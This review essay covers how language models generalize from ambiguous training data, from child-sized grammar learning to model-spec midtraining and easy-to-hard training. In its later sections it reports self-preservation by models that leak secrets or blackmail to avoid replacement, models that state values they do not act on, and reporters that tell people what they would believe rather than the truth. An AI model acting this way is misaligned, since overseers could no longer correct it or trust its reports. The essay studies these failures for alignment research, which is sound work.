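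| Construction | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 30 million | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 60.7 | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | 77.4 | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

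Transformers trained on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence, scored significantly above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The results support this best for islands and binding, where the transformers beat the 5-gram model at every size and improved with more text.

The question results give little support for this conclusion. A 5-gram model cannot connect the auxiliary at the front of *Will the man who did read the book leave?* to a main verb eight words later, yet it scored higher than the transformers on all three filtered texts. Its score at 10 million words also fell from 60.7% to 51.5% when the researchers put the direct evidence back, so scores can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the rule, and such a difference could easily explain the transformers'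 55.7%.

More child-scale text didn't help either, since the transformers' score on questions drifted down toward 50%. GPT-2 has the same design as the larger of these transformers but was trained on far more text, and it scored 78.7%. Training on that much text therefore seems to help, although GPT-2's text was also of a different kind. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0% on questions, higher at every size than those trained on child-sized speech and stories. Wikipedia's sentences averaged 23 words, compared with seven or eight in the other texts, so Wikipedia may have contained more center-embedded sentences, which had promoted the hierarchical rule in artificial English.

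The researchers may also have stopped training the transformers too soon for them to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. They ended each run when the model's predictions on held-out text stopped improving, but Murty and colleagues' networks adopted the hierarchical rule only long after that point. Nobody has shown that longer training has the same effect on natural text.

GPT-2's low score on *wanna* shows how much the result on a minimal pair can depend on particular words. *Wanna* is rare in written text, and models trained on Wikipedia also did badly. Yang and colleagues suggest that these models relied on which question words tend to go with which verbs.

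The averages also don't show failures on particular subtypes. At 10 million words, transformers scored 93.7% on islands formed with *whether* or *who*, as in the ungrammatical *What did the girl see whether he likes?* They scored 37.4% on islands formed by a noun with a relative clause, as in *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?* For binding, they scored 61.0% when they only had to choose the nearer noun, as in the table, and 44.6% when the nearer noun phrase contained another noun, as in *The boy said the girl's dad likes himself*.

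Direct evidence made little consistent difference. Transformers trained on 50 million words scored 54.1% on questions when the text included direct evidence and 53.8% when it was removed. In a statistical model of all the results, filtered text had a small advantage on questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting the complex sentences that provide this evidence may have made the remaining text easier to learn from. Such sentences are so rare that the result does not show whether a larger share would help, as one example for every ten ambiguous ones did for Ahuja and colleagues' transformers.

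Children improve faster than the transformers did. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six. Transformers trained on 100 million words reached 73.1%. The older children in Crain and Nakayama's study also formed correct questions about twice as often as the younger ones. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences, while the transformers chose between two sentences.

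To check the test sentences, the researchers also gave them to GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, which scored between 91.6% and 100% on every subtype. They showed it both sentences and asked which was grammatical, instead of measuring perplexity. GPT-5.4 could have used explicit knowledge about English grammar to answer, so its scores do not measure the same thing as the others.

### Three added biases

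If ordinary transformers learn less efficiently than children, a suitable inductive bias might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases to small transformers trained on 10 million words:

- A mild bias toward nesting came from 2,000 training steps on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, before any English.
- A strong bias toward phrase structure came from pushing the transformer's attention to follow the distances between words in a parse. A parsing program supplied the parses, so this network had help with structure, as McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured networks did.
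- A bias toward recent words imitated a young child's limited memory. It lowered the attention score of each earlier word in proportion to its distance.

The memory limit relaxed during training. For a word d positions back, the attention score in epoch t (the t-th pass through the data) was

score = (usual attention score) − 0.6ᵗ · d

After nine more epochs, the penalty had shrunk to about 1% of its original size, because 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.01.

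On three broad tests of English grammar, the parse-guided transformer did best and the one with limited memory came second. On POSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and varied between constructions. Parse guidance helped with questions and binding but not islands. Bracket training combined with limited memory did help with islands. A bias that improves a model's grammar overall may do little for the constructions in the innateness debate, although building in the same bias differently might have given other results.

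### Evidence supplied in another language

A learner could also get the missing evidence from another language. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with the two-stage training described earlier, in which only the first language could contain direct evidence for the hierarchical agreement rule.

Their filter was stricter than the one in POSH-Bench. It removed every sentence with a noun between the subject and its verb, even if the two nouns matched in number. It also removed sentences with deeply embedded clauses, because these are indirect evidence that sentences have phrase structure. Models that never saw the removed kinds of sentences in either language scored between 51.1% and 56.0% on artificial agreement sentences, little better than guessing. This result and the gains on binding in POSH-Bench hint that indirect evidence matters, but the studies tested different constructions and trained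 their models differently.

To find out how much the gains in English accuracy depended on shared words, the researchers varied how many tokens had the same code in both stages of training. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 |
| German | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 |
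| Russian | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

Sharing a thousand tokens worked about as well as sharing all of them. The gains nearly disappeared when no tokens were shared. The effect was statistically reliable for English and German with shared tokens, but not for Japanese.

On sentences from natural text, only the English-to-English effect was reliable, at 8.53 points. The estimate for German was negative. This test has far fewer sentences, so it could miss a small benefit.

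The method probably made transfer harder. During the English stage, Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the transformer's layers, so the network could adapt mainly by changing the numbers that represent each token. Because the two stages shared no tokens, the network had to learn from ambiguous text which tokens were singular or plural before it could use an agreement rule from the first stage.

### Pictures as a source of evidence

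Children also see much of what people talk about. A picture paired with *a cat with glasses walks* could show that the cat is walking and not the glasses, which might lead a learner to connect *walks* with *cat*. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (Kuribayashi and Baldwin, 2023) tested this idea with subject-verb agreement.

In one experiment, transformers learned to write image captions, starting from random weights. In almost all the training captions, the noun nearest the verb had the same grammatical number as the subject. For comparison, the same networks were also trained with random noise in place of the pictures. The test compared two versions of a caption, such as *two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer* and the same caption with *plays*.

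One dataset had about 349,000 photographs with captions from the web, and the other had 15,000 simple drawings of colored shapes. With no disambiguating captions in training, the networks did not prefer the hierarchical rule for the photographs. The scores below are for one of the image-processing networks, after the researchers added 1% of disambiguating captions to the training sets. They are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which guessing gives about 50.

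| Pictures | Training steps | With pictures | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 100 | 90.6 | 33.2 |
| Drawings | 500 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Photographs | 5,000 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| Photographs | 10,000 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

With drawings, the network learned the hierarchical answer much sooner, but the network without pictures caught up. Nine other pretrained image networks also produced early gains when used with drawings, of 5 to 39 points. With photographs, the early gains were at most about 4 points, with no reliable benefit later. Each result averages only two seeds.

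Captions often mention things that their photographs don't show. The caption *boys with eyes like that drive me crazy* accompanies a picture of a single boy, so the picture wrongly suggests that the subject is singular. Kuribayashi and Baldwin suggest that a learner may need other help to connect sentences to scenes, such as prior knowledge or a speaker's gaze and pointing.

The success with drawings is also limited because the subject was the first noun in every caption, so a network could have scored perfectly by making the verb agree with the first noun. The pictures may have made that simpler rule easier to find instead of helping the network learn a rule based on phrase structure.

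### What nativists and empiricists can claim

Nativists hold that children need innate knowledge specific to language, while empiricists hold that general ways of learning are enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates a learnability claim, that children's input is too poor to yield the right rules without innate knowledge, from a developmental claim about how children actually learn. Language models mainly provide evidence about learnability, which linguists had long judged by intuition. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) notes that it is hard to predict which parts of a language might help with learning another part, and that training a network is a way to find out.

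*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that models can help evaluate claims about what is necessary for learning a language even if they work very differently from the human mind. If a rule is claimed to be unlearnable from certain input without innate grammar, a single learner that has no innate grammar and learns the rule from that input refutes the claim. If a learner fails, that shows only that its own biases were insufficient.

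Empiricists can cite the POSH-Bench results on islands and binding. Transformers with no built-in grammar improved on both when trained on child-sized text, even though the researchers had removed nearly all the direct evidence for binding. Scarce direct evidence is therefore not enough to show that knowledge of a construction must be innate. Empiricists can also cite a proof, reported in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu and Chater, 2010), that for a wide class of languages a learner can recover the exact process that generates sentences just by observing samples. But the proof shows only that learning is possible in principle, not that a child hears enough sentences to do it.

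Nativists can point to yes/no questions, the original example. No network trained on child-sized natural text in these studies clearly learned the rule, although children do. Yedetore and colleagues set out four positions on what a learner needs in order to generalize from speech to children as children do:

- Any learner will succeed.
- Any learner that captures the statistical patterns of the speech will succeed.
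- Some general-purpose learners will succeed and others will not.
- Only learners with a hierarchical bias will succeed.

Yedetore and colleagues call the first position clearly false, since a model that tracks only pairs of words cannot learn some parts of grammar, whatever data it is trained on. Their results count against the second, because their networks predicted the speech well and still formed questions wrongly. The results cannot show which of the other two is right, but the researchers favor the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of language available, so these networks would probably have found clear evidence for the rule if the speech contained it.

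This reasoning assumes that the networks had the information children have. But transcripts leave out intonation, most clues to meaning and all social interaction, any of which might reveal phrase structure. Yedetore and Kim's results suggest that clues to meaning could help. Vision cannot be essential, though, since blind children learn language too.

Some linguists reject this approach entirely. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls such models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyze strings of words, while human language grows from minimal input. Experiments that train models on only 10 million words answer part of the objection about data. If the rest of the objection is correct, nativists can't use a network's failure on questions as evidence for innate grammar either.

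The two sides disagree less if "innate" includes general tendencies as well as grammatical rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) accepts that learners need innate biases but argues that these can be softer than strict grammatical rules and useful for tasks other than language. One example is a tendency to look for related information close together. Yang and colleagues' limited-memory transformers had such a bias, but it helped with islands only when combined with bracket training. No one has yet found a general bias that lets a network learn to form questions correctly from child-sized text.

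## Ambiguous demonstrations of a model's values

Yang and colleagues tried to give networks a useful bias by changing how they processed words. A developer can also try to create a bias by choosing what a model is trained on before the ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this with values instead of grammar in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different explanations for the same tastes in cheese, then trained both copies on the same statements of those tastes. Afterwards, the copies expressed different values on subjects unrelated to cheese.

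Some developers write a Model Spec or constitution, a document describing how their model should behave, and fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. These conversations usually fit more than one motive. For example, an assistant that never lies in them might value honesty, or it might only avoid lies that users could detect. Li and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining, in which the model trained on texts that resembled pretraining text but discussed the spec and the reasons behind it.

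### The cheese experiment

The ambiguous examples were short chats in which the assistant stated a preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, without giving a reason. At least three rules fit these answers. The assistant might like affordable things, like American things, or have tastes in cheese that reflect no wider value.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability and the other by loyalty to America.
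2. They generated documents from each spec and trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. This is a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and the copies had not yet learned to act as chat assistants.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese chats.
4. They tested the copies on subjects that the chats did not cover.

The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

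These results are averages over four seeds, with error bars of one standard error on each side. The standard error here is the standard deviation between runs divided by √4, or 2. If scores are normally distributed, error bars this wide from four runs contain the true average only about 61% of the time.

The testing also differs from that in the grammar experiments, where a single question could separate two rules. Here each value had its own test, so a model could score high on both or on neither. A high score therefore means little without a comparison to models given only part of the training.

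### Changing the prior instead of the data

Qin and colleagues changed the training sentences to see which rule a network would learn. Warstadt and colleagues compared models whose preferences came from ordinary pretraining text. Li and colleagues kept the ambiguous examples fixed and changed what the model learned before training on them.

Bayes' rule, which Perfors and colleagues applied to grammars, shows why this could work. For two values A and B and a set of examples D,

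p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(D | A) / p(D | B)] · [p(A) / p(B)]

If both values predict the cheese answers equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1. An ideal learner that favored A by four to one before the chats would still favor it by four to one afterwards, however many chats it saw. The documents can change the second ratio, which is the odds before the chats.

The cheese chats could still give such a learner some evidence that a value explains the assistant's tastes. The assistant has a series of cheap American favorites, but one with arbitrary tastes might just as well have liked Brie. The chats also show that the assistant has the tastes the documents attribute to "Llama".

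### Inferring a value or recalling one

The documents left the model little to infer, because they describe Llama's preferences and the reasons for them. The collection released with *Model Spec Midtraining* has 6,400 pro-America documents, including invented product reviews, podcast transcripts and test reports. About 1,400 belong to a theme called "Core Nationalistic Philosophy", and one of these discusses national loyalty as a virtue.

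A model could therefore learn from the documents that Llama is a nationalist who likes cream cheese, learn from the chats that it is playing this character, and recall the rest of the description when asked about politics. It would not have to infer a value from the answers about cheese. In most of the grammar experiments, by contrast, the models saw sentences that followed a rule but never saw the rule stated.

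Li and colleagues also tested copies trained on the documents and on following general instructions, but not on the cheese chats. These copies generalized less well than those trained on both the documents and the chats, which suggests that the chats helped.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured that contribution in an approximate reproduction with six models. They trained each model on the affordability documents, the pro-America documents or neither, and then fine-tuned it with and without the cheese chats. If T is the score for a value, the measure is

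interaction = T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model scores 0.40 with neither the chats nor the documents, 0.45 with only the chats, 0.60 with only the documents, and 0.75 with both. Adding the separate gains of 0.05 and 0.20 to the baseline would predict 0.65 with both, so the interaction is 0.10. One would expect a positive interaction if the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

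| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | **+0.160** |
| Gemma | **+0.115** | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | **+0.092** |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | **+0.199** | +0.010 |
| Granite | **+0.084** | **+0.062** |

The six values in bold are clearly above zero. Gemma's America score is marginal, and the other five are compatible with no interaction. Each result comes from one seed, so the uncertainty is probably larger than it appears from these comparisons. Baines and colleagues found strong evidence that the documents changed the models' values directly, but only weak evidence that they changed the effect of the chats.

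The interaction can be positive even when the chats weakened the value. OLMo was more pro-America after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the chats. Its interaction was positive only because the chats lowered the pro-America score even more, by over 0.09, in the copy that was not trained on the documents. The documents made this drop smaller, but they did not help OLMo learn the value from the chats.

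These results are better explained by the models recalling the value than by their inferring it from the ambiguous chats. The models learned much of the value by reading about it, and the chats sometimes made them express it more strongly.

### A preference that 164 examples reversed

Baines and colleagues also built a setting in which a single choice shows which of two motives a model follows. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages in a fictional world. One rule is to follow a charter that ignores cost and favors the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. The other is to maximize profit by hiring the cheapest crew. Both rules select the same crew in the 8,192 ambiguous examples but different crews in the test, where the charter's choice costs about one and a half times as much on average.

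The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. One copy was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Each copy made four passes through its own set of about 47.5 million tokens. After both were fine-tuned on the same ambiguous data, the first copy followed the charter in 90% of test cases and the second chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

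The researchers then replaced 2% of the ambiguous examples (164) with examples that favored the opposite motive. The first copy now followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the second chose the cheapest crew in 46%. Across three models, the mixture of fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than large changes in the number of document tokens did.

An ideal learner might reverse its conclusion too. The ambiguous examples are neutral, so the 164 others provide all the evidence about which motive is right. If the profit rule made each of them just 10% more probable than the charter did, together they would multiply the odds in favor of the profit rule by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. The documents may therefore have taught the model a lot despite the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that a developer who relies on documents to settle an ambiguity needs fine-tuning data with very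 few examples that favor the other interpretation.

In conversation, the copy that had switched to pursuing profit could still describe the charter. It endorsed the charter about as often as the copy that followed it, so asking the two copies about their values would not have revealed the difference.

The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. The charter documents raised a Gemma model's rate of charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. When the researchers let the model reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still hired the cheapest crew.

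In another experiment, Baines and colleagues asked whether documents could teach a rule that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. All the examples now favored the charter, but they involved only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of the two clauses with general descriptions. Part of the gains may therefore come from imitating those cases rather than applying a stated principle.

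### From cheese to an agent facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on agentic misalignment, harmful behavior by a model that can act on its own. In the test, the model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this, for example by leaking company secrets. The researchers used a spec that explained why an AI should not act to preserve itself, then fine-tuned the model on simple conversations that involved no such actions.

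Documents and fine-tuning together lowered the average rate of harmful behavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

Li and colleagues also report that Qwen3-32B reached almost zero even without the documents as the fine-tuning set grew toward 80,000 examples, provided that the examples included written reasoning. The test could then no longer distinguish the methods, so the documents may help most when demonstrations are scarce.

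Baines and colleagues obtained similar rates from the released models, but their own training runs were sensitive to contradictory examples. When none of the fine-tuning answers contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B behaved harmfully in 6% of cases with the documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the answers contradicted it, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. The documents lowered the rate by a similar amount in both conditions but did not prevent this increase.

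### Other tests of midtraining

In March 2026, two months before the cheese experiment, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported weaker effects. The researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs facing a choice between good and bad behavior. In one set the AIs behaved well, and in the other they behaved badly. A third model skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

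On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected, and the one trained on documents about good behavior scored highest. In more varied conversations, the two sets of documents mostly led to similar scores. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the model trained on documents about bad behavior outscored the one trained on documents about good behavior. OpenAI suggests that training on either set of documents might make misbehavior more salient to the model and help it learn good behavior later.

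This does not contradict the cheese result. OpenAI's documents explained why various AIs made their choices but did not describe one particular assistant's values, and OpenAI's later training was not designed to demonstrate a value. The study still shows that a preference learned from documents can fade in situations unlike those documents.

Anthropic had more success with documents about its constitution for Claude, combined with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), this training reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so the results do not show which difference mattered. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorize a constitution without adopting its values.

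In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then fine-tuned the model on chats that displayed those traits. The chats improved behavior on all four safety tests, which differed from the training chats, and the documents improved it on most of them. Early versions trained on the documents could name the traits when asked about important values but did not reliably show them in conversation.

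Documents can also influence which parts of a mixed example a model carries into new situations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-weight model on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a specially named mode. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice written in a distinctive style, such as German or verse, while telling it that it was in this mode. Outside the mode, the model kept some of the style but misbehaved in 17% of cases on a range of tests, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents. The results did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and an ordinary prompt asking for harmful advice during fine-tuning worked at least as well.

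### Well-behaved examples that teach misbehavior

Google DeepMind also created an ambiguous training set by accident. Its researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they trained it on examples of this. But the examples also fit the rule "always ask for clarification", and the model began to do so even when asked *What is 1+1?* Each example was reasonable on its own, and the problem was only in the set as a whole.

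Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) studied such failures deliberately in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 acceptable answers from one context, then asked them about another context where the same behavior would be wrong. For example, keeping research data so that others can check a result is good advice, but keeping app users' private data may be bad advice. The training answers fit both the rules "keep the data" and "keep the data if they are research data".

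The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning, as judged by another language model:

| Training context | Test context | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.6 → 29.2 | 3.0 → 43.6 | 3.4 → 51.1 |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 1.0 → 11.9 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 2.2 → 28.2 |
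| Describing dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety | 6.9 → 18.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 | 25.8 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The models had already learned to follow instructions, and most rarely gave bad answers about equality or privacy beforehand. They still applied the broader rule in many cases. The harm appeared mostly in the matching context, so general safety tests would have missed it.

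The rates may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Bakman and colleagues wrote test questions that closely resembled the training questions. When they reworded the test questions, the rate of bad answers on privacy fell but stayed well above its level before fine-tuning. They also found a smaller-scale version of the problem in an existing dataset. Fine-tuning on 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid, led to more unfair answers about groups of people than fine-tuning on random questions from the same dataset.

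Adding up to 4,000 general examples of safe behavior did not reliably help on the privacy task, but adding 50 good answers about privacy brought the rate back to about its original level. To use this fix, a developer has to know which context needs the added examples.

Bakman and colleagues trace the confusion to how the models represented the questions before fine-tuning. Questions from the two contexts produced similar internal activity, so training that changed responses to one kind also changed responses to the other. When the researchers made the internal activity for training questions less similar to that for test questions during fine-tuning, misaligned answers became much less common in most cases, and the models still learned from the training examples.

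## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, models carried a behavior from a context where it was right into one where it was wrong, and the same can happen between easy and hard problems. People can label easy problems reliably, so a developer might train a model on those and hope that it will also answer truthfully when nobody can check. But on easy problems, the true answer is also the one a person would believe. Easy problems are therefore an ambiguous training set that fits both "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would believe". These rules disagree only on problems hard enough for people to get wrong, so those problems make up the disambiguating test set.

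### A lookup that fits every short string

Two rules can agree on every easy case even when the training set contains all of those cases, correctly labeled. Yang, Li and colleagues give an example with strings of zeros and ones in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). The intended rule accepts a string if it is a block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four symbols, including the empty string. Only 01 and 0011 satisfy the intended rule, so a lookup table that accepts only those two strings fits the training set just as well.

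The shortest string on which the rules disagree is 000111, which the lookup rejects. More short strings would not help, because the training set already has all of them. A learner that prefers the shortest description may choose the lookup, since listing two strings can take less space than describing how to compare two blocks. Longer training strings would lengthen the list but not the general rule. In Perfors and colleagues' comparison, a grammar scored better than a list of sentence types for the same reason.

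The two rules disagree on only three of the 2,016 longer strings (those with five to ten symbols). The lookup would therefore score 99.9% on the longer strings while rejecting every one that it should accept.

### Truth and human belief

The contrast between truth and human belief comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Some actions might tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone.

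An obvious strategy is to train the reporter only on scenes that people fully understand. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit such data:

- The direct translator turns the predictor's information about the vault into an answer in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

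If people label every training scene correctly, the two reporters have the same training loss. They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator fits better because it also predicts their mistakes, so training on those labels would favor it over the honest reporter.

The report is a theoretical argument, so it leaves open how often real training would produce a human simulator.

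### One thousand hard questions

Suppose a researcher trains a model on easy true-or-false questions and then tests it on 1,000 hard ones. Common belief is wrong on 400 of them. All three of these models could have perfect scores on the easy questions:

| Model | 600 questions where common belief is right | 400 questions where common belief is wrong | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer and knows it every time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
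| Gives the answer that people believe | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Gives the true answer to the 20% it knows and guesses on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The second model has learned the rival rule. The third has learned the intended rule but often lacks the ability to answer correctly. Both score 60% overall, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish a wrong rule from weak ability, but the two models' scores on the 400 questions differ.

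Even a score of 0% on the 400 questions has two possible explanations. The model may know the true answers but give the popular ones, or it may have picked up the same misconceptions from its pretraining text. To help distinguish these, the researcher can run a control experiment, training another copy of the same model on different hard questions labeled with the true answers. If this copy scores 90% on the 400 questions, the first copy could probably have answered most of them, and its 0% came from the rule it learned. If the second copy also scores close to 0%, the researcher can't conclude much from the test about which rule the first copy learned.

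The control needs hard training questions where common belief is right as well as ones where it is wrong. If common belief were wrong on all of them, the copy could learn to reject whatever people believe. It would then score 100% on the 400 questions where common belief is wrong and 0% on the 600 where it is right.

Inoculation here would mean adding correctly labeled hard questions that people usually get wrong to the training data. This would show how many such questions it takes to change the rule the model learns, and so roughly how many expert labels a developer would have to pay for. The share needed might fall with more pretraining, as it generally did on the Mixed Signals Generalization Set.

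### Easy training data and accuracy on hard questions

In some experiments, models trained on easy questions did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly tested Llama-2-70B on four sets of questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge. They defined difficulty in several ways, such as by school level (high school versus college) and by the number of arithmetic steps a problem took (two or three versus six to eleven).

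The researchers gave the model eight or ten examples in a prompt, or trained it on 160 examples. They compared the result with the same model without examples and with a version that received hard examples:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the accuracy on hard test questions after that kind of training. A value of 100% means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones. With examples in the prompt, the model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on the main measures of difficulty. The percentage fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

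Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples get the model to use knowledge it already has, perhaps through an internal representation of truth. If so, the model would have learned the intended rule. But they measured only accuracy, which cannot confirm this. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose the model scores 50% without training and 62% after training on hard labels. A copy of the model that follows common belief gets all 400 disambiguating questions wrong but still scores 60%. It therefore recovers (60 − 50) / (62 − 50) = 83% of the gap.

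The questions also have established answers that experts generally believe, so a model that gives the answer an expert would believe could do as well as one that gives the true answer. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that the model imitates people who can only answer the easy questions.

Training on easy data can even work better than training on hard data when the hard labels contain more errors. On the high-school and college questions, it gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. The researchers assumed a fixed error rate for each kind of data. Shared misconceptions could do more harm than such errors, because they form a pattern that a model can learn.

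Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They measured difficulty by the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability exceeds difficulty by 2, the chance is 88%. The researchers fitted both numbers to results from more than 4,000 models for each of six datasets. They then sorted the questions in each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty.

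They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on one of ten difficulty groups at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Some models became less accurate than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups but much worse on the harder half.

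The two studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Kordi and colleagues' difficulty scores correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The scores' rank correlation with answer length was 0.56 on one mathematics dataset but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. Many questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for models.

Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Kordi and colleagues left out results on the group used for training, so their closest equivalent to a hard-label control was training on a neighboring group. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one group almost never improved accuracy on any other. Any training may have had little room to improve accuracy there, in which case the result is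 not evidence that easy training failed to transfer.

Kordi and colleagues also measured only accuracy. Their sorting method could still help researchers find disambiguating questions, because a question with a popular wrong answer tends to look hard. A question with a mistake in its answer key will look hard too, so a researcher would have to check the hardest group by hand.

### Reward models and named rivals

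Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a larger set of experiments in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Some tests measured only accuracy, while others showed which of two rules a model had learned. The researchers trained reward models, which judge which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgments to train other models. The intended rule was to choose the response that follows the instruction.

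The researchers made 69 pairs, each with a training set and a different test set. In six of them, they trained on easy problems, tested on hard ones of the same type, and measured only accuracy. LLaMA-30B, an earlier Meta model, scored about 75% on hard visual puzzles after training on easy ones. After training on easy programming problems, it judged hard ones slightly less accurately than a baseline that chose whichever response was more predictable under the original model.

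Other pairings tested for a particular rival rule. In these tests, the response that follows the instruction was not the one that the rival rule would favor. The table gives accuracy for some of them, where guessing scores 50%:

| Training data | Test | Baseline | After training | Trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Questions that invite a common misconception | 41% | 59% | 94% |
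| Programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
| Visual puzzles | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | Prompts that invite agreement with the user | 52% | 94% | 97% |

The last column corresponds to the hard-label control. Clymer and colleagues divide the score after training by the control score to estimate how much of its ability a model used. For the misconceptions, the result is 59 / 94 = 63%.

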